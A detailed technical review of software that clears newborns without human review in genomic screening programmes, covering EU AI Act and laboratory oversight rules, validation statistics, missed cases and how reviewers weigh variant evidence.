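Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override an output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

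Neither article requires a person to confirm every output. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent rule for diagnostics. The Act therefore does not forbid automatic clearance, but a programme would have to show that its oversight is effective for the babies whose results nobody reviews.

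Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, through which EU member states coordinate device rules, treats oversight as one way of controlling risk. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells's summary, *MDCG published new guidance on the interplay between the MDR & IVDR*, manufacturers should first remove risks through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and then supply safety information. A device's risk determines how much human oversight it needs. Under this approach, a developer who can remove a fault from the filter should do so rather than rely on a human check to catch it.

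Article 14 applies only if the law classifies the software as high-risk. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) sets out two conditions for medical AI to be high-risk. The AI must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and it must require assessment by a notified body (an independent organisation that assesses devices). The EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, the IVDR, sorts tests and their software into classes from A, the lowest risk, to D, the highest. AI in classes B, C and D meets both conditions.

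The IVDR puts human genetic testing in class C, along with newborn screening for disorders that can kill or severely disable a child unless they are detected and treated. Commercial AI for interpreting newborns' DNA would therefore be high-risk. Maheshwari and colleagues call the envisaged Dutch use "low-risk", but they are discussing how much to explain to parents, not its legal classification. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a manufacturer cannot avoid the high-risk label by choosing a lighter assessment route where the device rules offer one.

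In answers that are not legally binding, the Medical Device Coordination Group lists in-house devices, which hospitals build for their own use, as outside the high-risk category. Hogan Lovells notes that this holds unless a notified body assesses them. Under the IVDR, a device qualifies as in-house only if a health institution makes and uses it itself, does not produce it on an industrial scale and does not transfer it to another legal entity. A tool like CAPICE, running in the Groningen hospital that built it, could meet these conditions. It is much less clear that the tool would still qualify if the hospital supplied it to all five Dutch screening laboratories.

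Article 14 could therefore require human oversight of a model that a company sells, but not of the same model if a hospital builds it. The hospital would still have to support its staff's understanding of AI, as the AI Act requires of every organisation that provides or uses the technology. The 2026 amendments make clear that organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

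The Act may also exclude fixed-rule filters like the Generation Study's, which clears babies without review, even though it covers models that only rank variants for a scientist. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The filter may still need approval as a diagnostic device. The Act does not apply to England's programme in any case, because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

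### Dates that may still move

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. For AI in regulated products, which include diagnostic devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than before. They start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for the uses that the Act lists separately in Annex III.

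Systems on the market before the start date do not have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly. Developers and users of AI intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design does not change. This deadline would probably apply to software for a national screening programme such as the Dutch one.

The duties could change before they start. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit requirements of the AI Act because device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26, which includes the duty to assign oversight to competent people.

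MedTech Europe (2026), which represents the device industry, argued for applying the high-risk requirements through the device regulations alone, and expressed disappointment when the Omnibus negotiators kept medical technologies under both those regulations and the AI Act. A separate Commission proposal, published in December 2025 and still under discussion, would make a larger change by moving diagnostic devices to another part of the AI Act. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them directly. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, expected this revision to become the main forum for settling the overlap. Laboratories planning for 2028 cannot yet be sure which law will define human oversight for them.

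### The laboratory director and the accreditation standard

In the US, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) make each laboratory's director responsible for its overall operation and the quality of its results. The director can delegate many duties to qualified staff but remains responsible for ensuring that staff perform them properly. A laboratory that develops its own test must also establish how well the test performs before reporting patients' results.

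Under CLIA, a named person is thus accountable for each result but does not generally have to look at it. A director could approve automatic clearance based on a validation study and would be accountable if the study proved inadequate. In Maheshwari and colleagues' terms, a professional keeps end responsibility even without controlling the individual classification.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, tried to add a second layer of oversight. Its 2024 rule would have phased in device requirements for laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, and the FDA withdrew it that September. The National Academies had expected such regulation to make it slower and more expensive to revalidate a sequencing test after a change, such as the addition of a gene. The ruling removed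 that obstacle, along with the prospect of routine FDA review for these tests. It concerned tests that laboratories perform as a service, so it does not by itself exempt interpretation software that a company sells as a product.

Many countries also accredit medical laboratories against an international standard, ISO 15189. The IVDR requires laboratories that use in-house devices to comply with this standard or with equivalent national rules. The 2022 edition of the standard requires authorised staff to review results before release and the laboratory to specify who may release them, but it also explicitly allows automated selection, review and release of results.

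A laboratory that automates these steps must define its criteria, validate and approve them before use, and ensure that the staff responsible for release understand them. It must be able to identify which results the system held back for human review, and to suspend automatic release quickly. These conditions suit automatic clearance better than anything in Article 14. However, routine blood tests are a much easier case than a genome, because a machine can compare a value with a known range.

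The standard also requires laboratories to recheck the criteria after the system changes. This is necessary because retraining can change the appropriate threshold, as it did for CAPICE. A laboratory that installed the new version but kept the old threshold would flag far more variants than it intended. If it instead applied the new threshold to the old version, it would release low-chance results for babies whose variants it should have flagged.

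## Babies cleared by software without human review

NewbornsInSA, a research study in South Australia, has built automatic clearance into a laboratory process that gained ISO 15189 accreditation in April 2025. In *Semi-automated genomic newborn screening highlights complexities in reporting*, Chowdhury, Marri and colleagues (2026) describe how they designed the process, tested it on 46 stored blood spots and then applied it to the first 100 newborns.

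The study sequences each baby's whole genome but analyses only 613 genes. The team started with the 605 genes that BabyScreen+ uses and asked local specialists what to change. The specialists kept all 605 and proposed 25 more, of which the team accepted eight. One was *F8*, the gene affected in haemophilia A. Standard sequencing software cannot reliably detect two inversions (stretches of DNA turned back to front) that cause many severe cases, so it is likely to clear a boy who has one of them. The team knew this but included the gene because the software can detect the variants that cause more than half of all cases.

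### The filter, step by step

Much of the filtering takes place in Emedgene, a commercial program from Illumina. It annotates each variant, which means attaching information such as how common the variant is and what it probably does to the protein. A script that the team wrote then sorts the babies. In outline, the steps are:

1. Keep only variants in the 613 genes.
2. Drop probable errors. These include variants with a low quality rating and variants that turn up in more than 10% of the laboratory's own samples, unless ClinVar lists them as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. A small variant must also appear in more than 20% of the DNA fragments that cover its position.
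3. Drop common variants. The ceiling is a population frequency of 1% for recessive conditions and 0.1% for dominant ones. For variants already known to be pathogenic, it is 5%.
4. Keep variants that are likely to alter the protein, along with any that databases already list as pathogenic.
5. Check that the variants fit the gene's mode of inheritance, so that a recessive condition needs two.
6. Flag a remaining variant if ClinVar has at least one pathogenic or likely pathogenic classification for it, if it probably disables the protein, or if it swaps one amino acid for another and a computer score predicts damage or faulty splicing.
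7. Send the baby to a reviewer if any variant is flagged. Otherwise, assign a low-chance result.

The two frequency ceilings differ because a recessive disease requires two copies of a variant, while a dominant disease requires only one. If a variant makes up a share $q$ of a gene's copies in the population, roughly $q^2$ of babies inherit two copies of it and $2q$ inherit one. A recessive variant at the 1% ceiling would therefore affect about one baby in 10,000, whereas a dominant variant with the same frequency would affect about one in 50, far too many for a rare childhood disease.

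The script applies these fixed rules to every baby and does not learn from data. But computer scores for damage and splicing often come from trained models, so a new version of a score could change which babies the script clears even if nobody edits the script.

Emedgene also uses AI to list "most likely candidate" variants for a person to review. The ranking is based on each variant's effect on the protein, its frequency in healthy populations, the mode of inheritance and published links between the gene and disease. The script used fixed rules to clear babies without review, and those rules do not include the AI ranking, which only helped select the variants that reviewers saw.

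### Results in stored samples and in newborns

The 46 stored samples came from children whom the health service had already investigated, so the team knew the right answers. The analyst who reviewed the variants did not. The script sorted the samples as follows:

| Known result | Samples | Cleared | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on the study's list | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Disease in a gene outside the list | 2 | 2 | 0 |
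| Carrier of a recessive condition | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Variant of uncertain significance | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| No relevant variant | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The script sent all 31 known positives to review and cleared nine of the 15 negatives. It recognises carriers well because counting variants is a simple rule. It cleared none of the samples with a variant of uncertain significance, because a person has to judge whether the evidence that such a variant causes disease is too weak.

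The whole process missed one of the 31 affected children, a sensitivity of 97%. The script had flagged this child, but the analyst classified the child's *ETHE1* variant as uncertain without the biochemical results that had supported the original diagnosis.

Among the first 100 newborns, the script cleared 53 and flagged 47. Five of the flagged babies received a high-chance result, so the script had cleared 53 of the 95 babies with negative results (56%). In this phase, the team ran manual review in parallel with the script, so the 53 cleared babies also had a human check, which led to no high-chance results.

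That is weak evidence that clearance is safe. Chowdhury and colleagues expect about 2–3% of babies to have a reportable finding, so even an unfiltered group of 53 newborns would include only one or two. The reviewers also saw only the variants that earlier filters had kept, so they would have been no more likely than the script to find any harmful variant those filters had removed.

### What the AI ranking missed and what it added

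The team compared the AI ranking with its own custom filters in Emedgene on the 46 stored samples. The filters produced 231 small variants for a person to review and the AI ranking produced 192, a reduction of 17%, or slightly less than one variant per baby. The results were mostly comparable, but the ranking missed one child's disease-causing variant and flagged another variant that the team did not want.

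The child had inherited the missed variant, a small deletion in the immune system gene *C2*, from both parents. ClinVar lists the variant as pathogenic, but it appears in 1.135% of the copies of the gene in gnomAD, a large reference database of human variants. Both the AI ranking and the custom filter for variants inherited from both parents missed it because it was too common.

A variant can be fairly common and still cause a rare recessive disease, because most people who have it are healthy carriers. At a frequency of 1.135%, about one baby in 7,800 would inherit it twice:

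$$0.01135^2\approx0.00013$$

The team's separate filter for known pathogenic variants found it because that filter had a higher ceiling of 5%, which the team had set to allow for such exceptions, including the most familiar cystic fibrosis variant. A fixed rule had caused the same error as the AI, but the team could see that the rule's ceiling was responsible and had already written an exception.

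The unwanted variant was in *BRCA2*. A child who inherits two harmful *BRCA2* variants can have Fanconi anaemia, which is on the study's list. A single harmful variant raises the risk of breast cancer in adulthood, which is not on the list. The custom filters dropped the single variant because they require two for this gene. The AI ranking put it forward because users cannot specify inheritance patterns in its gene list.

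The same problem then arose with a newborn. A different *BRCA2* variant was found before the team had limited the ranking, and the multidisciplinary team had to decide how to handle a finding that nobody had meant to look for. It issued a low-chance result and reported the variant separately. The parents took the news well and sought testing for themselves. But the child can no longer decide as an adult whether to know, and preserving that choice is one reason for leaving adult-onset conditions off the list.

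In this test, AI ranking saved little work, and a laboratory that relied on it alone would have missed the child with the *C2* deletion. The test covered only one version of the AI and 46 samples, which is too little evidence to determine whether AI ranking is better or worse than rules.

### How many misses 31 samples could hide

The script flagged all 31 known positives, but 31 is a small number. If the script's true miss rate is $m$, the chance that it flags all of them is $(1-m)^{31}$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

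$$(1-m)^{31}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad m=1-0.05^{1/31}\approx0.092$$

A script that misses about 9% of affected babies would therefore still pass this test one time in 20. To bring the bound down to 1%, the script would have to flag 299 known positives without a miss. At a yield of 2–3%, a programme would have to screen 10,000 to 15,000 newborns to find that many, and it would also have to learn of every affected baby the software cleared.

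BabyScreen+ tested its filter on 47 known positives and missed one, according to the supplement to *Genomic newborn screening*, the programme's report on its first 1,000 babies. One miss in 47 gives an upper bound on the miss rate of about 9.7%, almost the same as the bound from no misses in 31. The filter also cleared 29 of 61 known negatives.

The missed case involved a multi-nucleotide variant, in which two or more neighbouring DNA letters differ from the reference. Software can get these wrong by reading each change separately. For example, CAC codes for the amino acid histidine. Changing the first letter gives TAC (tyrosine), and changing the last gives CAA (glutamine). Neither change looks drastic alone, but together they give TAA, where the cell stops building the protein.

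These bounds also hold only if future babies resemble the test samples, which they probably will not. All 31 NewbornsInSA positives already had a molecular diagnosis. Laboratories often submit the variants behind such diagnoses to ClinVar, where the script's first criterion will find them. Harmful variants that nobody has described before are harder to detect, and the true miss rate among babies who have them could be well above 9%.

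Software could also miss an affected baby for reasons unrelated to its rules, such as a missing file. Two of the 31 positives had spinal muscular atrophy caused by a deletion of *SMN1*. The deletions appeared only in a separate file produced by a specialised tool, and Chowdhury and colleagues warn that a laboratory could easily miss them if nobody uploaded that file to Emedgene. The laboratory's second program, VariantGrid, does not yet support deletions and could not have caught the mistake. Without a check for missing files, a script would find no *SMN1* variant and clear the baby.

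### What other programmes send to a person

All the main programmes use software to select variants for review, but they set very different limits on what reaches a reviewer. BabyDetect, a Belgian project, screened newborns in one Liège maternity ward. The table's row for BeginNGS, a US programme, describes a 2022 prototype that its developers tested on existing data.

| Programme | Variants that send a baby to a reviewer | Babies reviewed | Known cases missed in testing |
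|---|---|---|---|
| NewbornsInSA | Known pathogenic; likely to disable the protein; other changes with a high computer score | 47 of 100 | 0 of 31 |
| BabyScreen+ | Known pathogenic; likely to disable the protein; other changes with a match in the literature | 549 of 1,000 | 1 of 47 |
| Generation Study | Known pathogenic; likely to disable the protein; loss of *SMN1* | 3–5% (estimate) | 132 of 689 |
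| BabyDetect | Known pathogenic | 88 of 3,847 | No comparable test |
| BeginNGS prototype | Known pathogenic | Simulation only | 15 of 119 |

The last column cannot be used to rank the programmes, because each team tested its filter on different patients. The workloads differ so much because the two Australian programmes let through some amino acid changes that no database lists as pathogenic. These changes are numerous and usually harmless, but a person has to review each one.

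For GUARDIAN, the BabyScreen+ supplement gives only results, not how many babies had human review. It lists 147 high-chance results among 3,982 babies, and 120 of those results were true positives. If a person confirms each high-chance result, reviewers saw at least 3.7% of the babies. Most of the high-chance results (92) were for G6PD deficiency, an enzyme disorder that the Generation Study does not screen for, so differences in review workload depend on the gene list as well as the filter.

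#### Reviewing half the babies

In BabyScreen+, software cleared 451 of the 1,000 babies. It flagged 1,045 variants in the other 549, and reviewers excluded all but 36 of these on a first look. After fully assessing those 36, they reported 18 variants in 16 babies. 557 of the flagged variants, more than half, were copy-number variants (deletions or duplications of longer stretches of DNA), and none of these was reportable.

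The team then modelled stricter filters on the same babies:

| Filter | Babies cleared | High-chance results lost |
|---|---|---|
| As used in the study | 451 | 0 |
| Without copy-number variants | 656 | 0 |
| Also without variants found only in the literature | 706 | 1 |
| Previously known pathogenic variants only | 823 | 1 |

The baby missed by the last two filters had a *GNAS* variant that swaps one amino acid for another. Using the last filter instead of the second would give reviewers 167 fewer babies to check but miss that one. The Medical Republic's *Newborn genetic screening already changing lives* reports that the team has identified changes that would cut manual review of low-chance results from about half to 20%. Of the filters in the supplement, only the one restricted to known variants reduces review that much, so unless the team has since found another way, the change would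 have left one of the 16 babies without their result.

Dropping copy-number variants would lose none of the 16 high-chance results, but that sample is too small to show that none would be lost in a larger group. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the share lost is $1-0.05^{1/16}$, or 17%. Deletions cause some of the diseases that such programmes screen for, as the two *SMN1* cases in South Australia show.

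#### Reviewing one baby in 25

Kaplanis, Deen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the variant prioritization strategy for genomic newborn screening*, explain how the Generation Study limits manual review to 3–5% of babies. Its filter accepts a variant from ClinVar if at least one laboratory has called it pathogenic or likely pathogenic and no more than one has called it benign or likely benign. For 12 genes, including the cystic fibrosis gene *CFTR*, the filter ignores the public databases and uses only a list that Genomics England's specialists compiled. Before the filter switched to this list, it flagged about 2.2% of 34,410 people for *CFTR*, or roughly 750. Afterwards it flagged about ten.

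Clearing babies without human review lowers sensitivity. Genomics England's *Analytical validity* estimates sensitivity at 79.65%, based on 689 people with a known diagnosis, although the same page says 557 of them were found, which is 80.8%. Most of the missed variants swap one amino acid for another and appear in neither ClinVar nor QIAGEN, a commercial database. The Australian programmes would send at least some variants of this kind to a reviewer.

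The figure may understate how well the filter works. The patients in the original test were aged up to 76, and nobody had checked that their diseases were ones the study looks for. Of 25 patients with variants in genes for which the filter uses only the internal list, 24 had no condition relevant to newborn screening. Eighteen of them had variants in *PMM2*, which can cause more than one disease, and their disease was not the one on the study's list. But variants that have already led to a diagnosis are more likely to be in a database, which would make the filter look better than it is. Kaplanis and colleagues acknowledge both biases, and nobody yet knows which is larger.

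Genomics England chose this balance to spare families and hospitals false alarms. In *New research sets out an effective framework for genomic newborn screening*, the organisation calls 80% "an acceptably high sensitivity for a screening study". That is reasonable as long as the sequencing supplements other care. Babies in the study still have the standard heel-prick test, and most of the other conditions on the list are not otherwise screened for, so finding four in five is a large improvement. That sensitivity would no longer be reasonable if a doctor used a low-chance result as a reason not to test a sick child.

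#### Reviewing only known variants

BabyDetect used a stricter filter. Its software sorted between 4,000 and 11,000 variants per baby and flagged only those already classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The project says 1% of samples needed manual review, but the 71 cases it reported and the 17 it dismissed after review alone make up 2.3% of samples.

One baby whom the software cleared was later referred to doctors with jaundice, blocked bile flow and scaly skin. Diagnostic sequencing found that the child had inherited the same harmful variant in *TJP2* from both parents. The variant was in the screening data, but the software had not flagged it because neither the project's own list nor ClinVar contained it. The project has since added it to its list.

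This variant cuts the protein short. The filters in England and Australia also flag unknown variants that are likely to disable a protein, and a filter with that rule would probably have sent the baby to a reviewer, provided that *TJP2* was on the gene list. Adding the rule would require some extra review, but reviewers would not have to assess every rare amino acid change.

Kingsmore, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A genome sequencing system for universal newborn screening, diagnosis, and precision medicine*, tested the BeginNGS prototype with about 29,900 known variants for 388 conditions. They estimate that this makes interpretation about 1,000 times less work than in diagnostic sequencing. In 2,208 critically ill children, the search found 104 of the 119 diagnoses that doctors had already made by sequencing, or 87%. It also found 15 previously unreported conditions. The abstract's sensitivity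 of 88.8% seems to include these 15 conditions as successes, since $(104+15)/(119+15)=0.888$. The 15 missed diagnoses are a more useful measure of what a known-variant filter loses.

### Finding the babies that the software missed

A wrong low-chance result triggers no confirmatory test, and the child may stay well for years. NewbornsInSA reported one variant in *SCN5A*, a gene linked to dangerous heart rhythms, with published ages of onset from 14 to 60. It reported another in *MT-RNR1* that can cause deafness if the child receives certain antibiotics. If software had cleared the baby with this variant, the error might have gone unnoticed unless the child received one of those drugs and lost hearing.

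Even when a missed child falls ill, the laboratory may not find out. The doctor who makes the diagnosis may not know that the child took part in a screening study, or may assume that screening has ruled out a genetic cause. Any single gene also has too few cases to reveal a pattern of misses. Genomics England notes that the conditions are too rare for it to measure sensitivity gene by gene.

Laboratories therefore have to look for cases the software missed. Random audits rarely catch rare misses. If the software missed one baby in every 10,000 it cleared, reviewers would have to re-examine about 30,000 cleared babies to have a 95% chance of finding one. A small random sample is better at exposing faults that affect many babies, such as a file that nobody uploaded. A laboratory could also re-review babies with a variant that failed only one rule. The *C2* deletion would have stood out in such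 a sample, because ClinVar lists it as pathogenic and it failed only the frequency rule. With either approach, the reviewer has to see the unfiltered list of variants.

#### Biochemical tests and health records

Parallel biochemical tests independently check every baby, but only for the conditions they cover. One of the five NewbornsInSA babies with a high-chance result had MCAD deficiency, a disorder of fat metabolism, which the heel-prick test had already found. If the software had cleared that baby, the laboratory would have learned of the error almost immediately. Australia's heel-prick test covers 32 conditions, according to Scimex's *Newborn genomic screening enables more lifesaving diagnoses*. In *Genomic newborn screening*, standard screening detected only one of the 16 babies with high-chance results, so it could not have revealed the error if software had cleared any of the other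 15.

For conditions without a biochemical test, the best way to find missed cases is probably to check later medical records. A programme can compare its list of cleared babies with rare disease registers or genetic laboratory results, and review the original data for each match. This would systematically find cases like the *TJP2* baby, but it takes years, requires consent and data links from the start, and misses children who are never diagnosed. BabyDetect has changed its consent form so that it can contact families when the child turns one, which will help only with diseases that appear in the first year. The ethics approval for NewbornsInSA allows the team to recontact families and re-analyse the data if a child develops symptoms.

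#### Running old data through new software

With stored data, a laboratory can also repeat the filtering whenever the software changes. Genomics England's *Release notes* show why this is useful, describing two faults that could have led the Generation Study's software to clear an affected baby. Until December 2024, the software could miss a baby with two different harmful variants in a recessive gene, under a particular combination of conditions in the data. Until June 2025, it could miss multi-nucleotide variants of the CAC-to-TAA kind, in which only the combined change disables the protein. The study had been recruiting since spring 2024, before either fault was fixed.

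The reference data also change. Until November 2025, the filter used the April 2023 version of ClinVar, so a variant that laboratories first classified as pathogenic in mid-2023 could go unflagged for more than two years unless another source or rule picked it up. In March 2025, Genomics England added 291 *CFTR* variants to its internal list. In December 2025, the study stopped using QIAGEN's database, which could leave some previously flagged variants unflagged, although other sources may still flag some of them. The notes up to that month contain no mention of re-running the data of babies whom earlier versions had cleared.

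Re-running the analysis would use data that the laboratory already has, but someone would have to review the newly flagged babies and contact families who received a low-chance result months or years before. The laboratory also needs to test each new version on known positive cases, and to add more cases when the gene list grows. Genomics England states that it did not update its test cases when it added 97 genes, so its sensitivity estimate does not cover those genes.

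#### Results by ancestry

An overall miss rate can hide large differences between groups. Babies whose ancestry is poorly represented in the databases could have both more missed cases and more false alarms. Kaplanis and colleagues say they do not understand well how their estimates differ for people of non-European ancestry, and they call for validation in genetically diverse groups.

Small validation sets cannot reliably show whether miss rates differ by ancestry. Suppose, for illustration, that five of the 31 known positives in South Australia had been from non-European families. Even if the software flagged all five, its miss rate in that group could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/5}$, or 45%, at one-sided 95% confidence. Laboratories would probably have to pool their known positives across programmes and record ancestry in the same way to measure the difference.

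## How a flagged variant is checked

The reviewer of a flagged case has to work out whether the variant causes a disease that the programme screens for. Chowdhury and colleagues report that this took from minutes to several hours per variant in NewbornsInSA. One variant that reached their reviewers was in *MITF*, a gene the study screens because some variants in it cause Waardenburg syndrome type 2A, which can leave a child deaf. The baby had one altered copy of the gene.

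### Following one variant through review

The reviewer first makes sure that the variant is real. NewbornsInSA reads each position about 30 times, and a variant in one of a baby's two copies of a gene should appear in roughly half of the DNA fragments that cover it. If each fragment is equally likely to come from either copy, the chance that a genuine variant appears in six or fewer of 30 fragments is

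$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{30}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{30}\approx0.0007$$

The study's 20% floor therefore discards almost no genuine variants of this kind. A variant in far fewer than half the fragments is probably an artefact or a change that only some of the baby's cells have.

Next, the reviewer checks how common the variant is. A variant that causes a severe dominant disease in childhood cannot be more common than the disease, unless many people with the variant stay well. Genomic newborn screening in the UK found a baby with a variant in *COL1A2*, one of the main genes for osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle bone disease). Laboratories had classified the variant as pathogenic, but a larger edition of gnomAD then showed that it was too common to fit that classification. UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 adult volunteers, included 44 people with the variant, and none had a recorded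 diagnosis. Specialists reclassified it as a variant of uncertain significance, although some of the patients known to have it have fragile bones.

Reclassification also goes the other way. In *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance in type 1 collagen genes*, Balasubramanian (2026) describes how her team reassessed the uncertain variants in England's osteogenesis imperfecta database under updated guidelines and turned uncertain results into ones doctors could act on. A reviewer's answer therefore depends partly on when the review is done.

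The reviewer then looks up earlier classifications in ClinVar and reads the reasons behind them, since two laboratories may have based their classifications on the same patient. Programmes can turn some of this work into rules. In the Generation Study, Kaplanis and colleagues manually examined variants that their filter had flagged in several people. They put low-penetrance variants and recurrent artefacts on an exclusion list, and specificity rose by about 5%.

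Published cases are harder to search than databases because a variant can have several names. NewbornsInSA lists the *MITF* variant as p.(Glu425Lys), but many papers use E318K. Both names describe the same change from glutamic acid to lysine, numbered on different versions of the protein. A reviewer who searches for only one name could miss the most important paper.

Functional experiments test whether the altered gene still works, for example by measuring an enzyme's activity. *Variant-specific RNA testing resolves variants of uncertain significance in exome testing* describes a family with a variant in *COL1A1*, the other main gene for osteogenesis imperfecta. A splicing model gave the variant a high score of 0.84, but the laboratory still reported it as uncertain because the family was small and nobody had tested the variant. The laboratory later examined RNA from the patient's blood and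 found extra genetic material in about 18% of the gene's transcripts and in none from the controls. Screening programmes do not routinely order such experiments.

The reviewer also has to establish how the variant is inherited. Thirty genes on the NewbornsInSA list cause both dominant and recessive conditions. One baby had a single altered copy of *PTPRQ*, which is linked to both dominant and recessive deafness. Researchers had reported only one variant as causing the dominant form, and the baby had a different one, so the team treated the baby as a carrier.

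The *MITF* variant failed the last check, which is whether the variant causes the condition on the list. Studies link it to melanoma and kidney cancer but not to Waardenburg syndrome, so the team issued a low-chance result. A high pathogenicity score would not have helped the team decide, because the variant is harmful, but not in the way the study screens for. Variants in *RET* and *NR5A1* failed for the same reason. The team had reported an adult cancer risk separately for the *BRCA2* baby, but for the *MITF* baby it recorded only the low-chance result.

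If a variant still looks pathogenic or likely pathogenic after these checks, the multidisciplinary team discusses it before anyone reports it. Specialists in the disease often help decide.

### Adding up the evidence

Reviewers combine the evidence under rules that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology (ACMG/AMP) published in 2015. Each kind of evidence has a code, such as PS3 for sound functional experiments that show damage and BS3 for those that show none. Computer predictions count under PP3 if they suggest harm and under BP4 if they do not. Reviewers also grade the strength of each piece of evidence, from supporting to very strong.

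The American bodies have spent several years on a points-based revision of the 2015 rules, but research published in 2026 still uses the 2015 version. For example, *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (Saadat and Fellay, 2026) combines the 2015 rules with 2019 guidance on functional experiments from ClinGen, a US-funded programme whose expert panels classify variants and publish their reasons. UK laboratories follow a national version of the rules, which their professional association updated in 2024.

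ClinGen members have also put the rules into Bayesian form, which makes it possible to calculate how much each piece of evidence should change the reviewer's mind. The calculation uses odds. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, so 10% is 1 to 9. Then

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{evidence odds}\times\text{prior odds}$$

The prior odds describe how likely the variant is to be pathogenic before the reviewer looks at the evidence. The evidence odds measure how much more often one would see such evidence with a pathogenic variant than with a harmless one. The usual values are:

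| Strength of evidence | Points | Evidence odds |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.3 |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 |

Reviewers add points for evidence that the variant causes disease and subtract points for evidence that it is harmless. Adding points is equivalent to multiplying the odds that the variant causes disease. Reviewers classify a variant with six to nine points as likely pathogenic and one with ten or more as pathogenic. This method assumes that each piece of evidence is independent, so reviewers must not count the same patient or experiment twice.

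Six points correspond to evidence odds of about 81. With the standard prior of 10%, this gives

$$81\times\frac{1}{9}=9,\qquad\frac{9}{1+9}=90\%$$

and 90% is the conventional threshold for "likely pathogenic".

### How much a computer score may count

Under the 2015 rules, computer predictions could count only as supporting evidence. In 2022, a ClinGen group calibrated several widely used scores for amino acid changes and concluded that high scores could count as moderate evidence, and that the highest scores from the best tools could count as strong evidence.

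Researchers calibrate a score using variants already known to be pathogenic or harmless, by comparing how often a given range of scores occurs in each group. If 19% of the pathogenic variants fall in the range but only 1% of the harmless ones do, a score in that range has evidence odds of 19, which is strong evidence. The ClinGen group also advised laboratories to choose one tool in advance, because the calibrated odds no longer apply if a reviewer consults five tools and keeps the most alarming result.

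Even strong evidence counts for only four points. From a prior of 10%, it raises the probability that a variant is pathogenic to about 68%, well short of the 90% needed to report it. A calibrated score can therefore make a variant reportable only when combined with other evidence.

Many scores give much weaker evidence at the thresholds that laboratories use to filter variants. The original CAPICE threshold flagged 95% of pathogenic variants and 50% of neutral ones, so a score above it has evidence odds of only $0.95/0.50=1.9$, slightly too low to count as supporting evidence. The odds are almost the same for GPN-MSA, a model trained on aligned DNA from 100 species. Boulaimen, Fossi and colleagues (2024) found in *Integrating Large Language Models for Genetic Variant Classification* that its best threshold flagged 76% of pathogenic variants and 41% of benign ones. A score far above either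 threshold should be stronger evidence, but calibration is needed to measure how much stronger.

Double counting is easy to overlook when a reviewer uses predictor scores. In *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence*, researchers used the predictor FuncVEP in an automatic ACMG classification under PP3 and BP4. If a predictor was trained on a functional experiment and the reviewer also counts that experiment under PS3, the same result is counted twice. A score can also be counted twice if a filter has already used it to decide which variants a person sees. If the laboratory estimates its prior from those flagged variants, the prior already includes the effect of the score.

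### The same evidence in a healthy baby

The 10% prior suits a diagnostic laboratory. When a child has had several unexplained fractures, the doctor orders a test of the genes that affect bone, and a rare variant in one of them has a fair chance of being the cause. A healthy baby has no symptoms to narrow the search, so the prior is lower.

With a prior of 1%, the evidence that gave 90% in the diagnostic laboratory gives

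$$81\times\frac{1}{99}\approx0.82,\qquad\frac{0.82}{1+0.82}\approx45\%$$

The variant would still have its six points and the label "likely pathogenic", but it would be slightly more likely to be harmless than harmful. To reach 90% from a 1% prior, the reviewer would need evidence odds of 891, 11 times as high. The effect of the prior is easiest to see side by side:

| Prior | Strong score alone (odds 18.7) | Six points (odds 81) | Ten points (odds about 1,500) |
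|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 45% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 7% | 60% |

The 1% and 0.1% priors are illustrations. The real prior depends on the gene and on the filters the variant has already passed, and a filter that drops common variants raises it considerably. The prior matters little for a variant that laboratories have seen in hundreds of patients, because that evidence far outweighs it. It matters most for a new amino acid change, where the reviewer has little evidence besides a score. Machine learning also has the most potential to help with these variants.

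A tool or threshold developed on sick patients can mislead a reviewer checking a healthy baby's variant, even if its evidence odds are correct. The reviewer also has less evidence to add, because the baby has no symptoms that match the disease and the laboratory usually has no family members' DNA to compare.

### What adult health records show about penetrance

Incomplete penetrance lowers the baby's risk further. If harmless variants add no risk, the chance that the baby develops the disease is the probability that the variant is pathogenic multiplied by its penetrance. With a penetrance of 60%, the chance is 54% if the variant is 90% likely to be pathogenic and 27% if it is 45% likely.

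Many healthy people seem to have disease-causing variants. Low penetrance is one possible reason. Another, according to *Exploring penetrance of clinically relevant variants in over 800,000 humans*, is that some of the variants may be errors in the sequencing data or in the databases.

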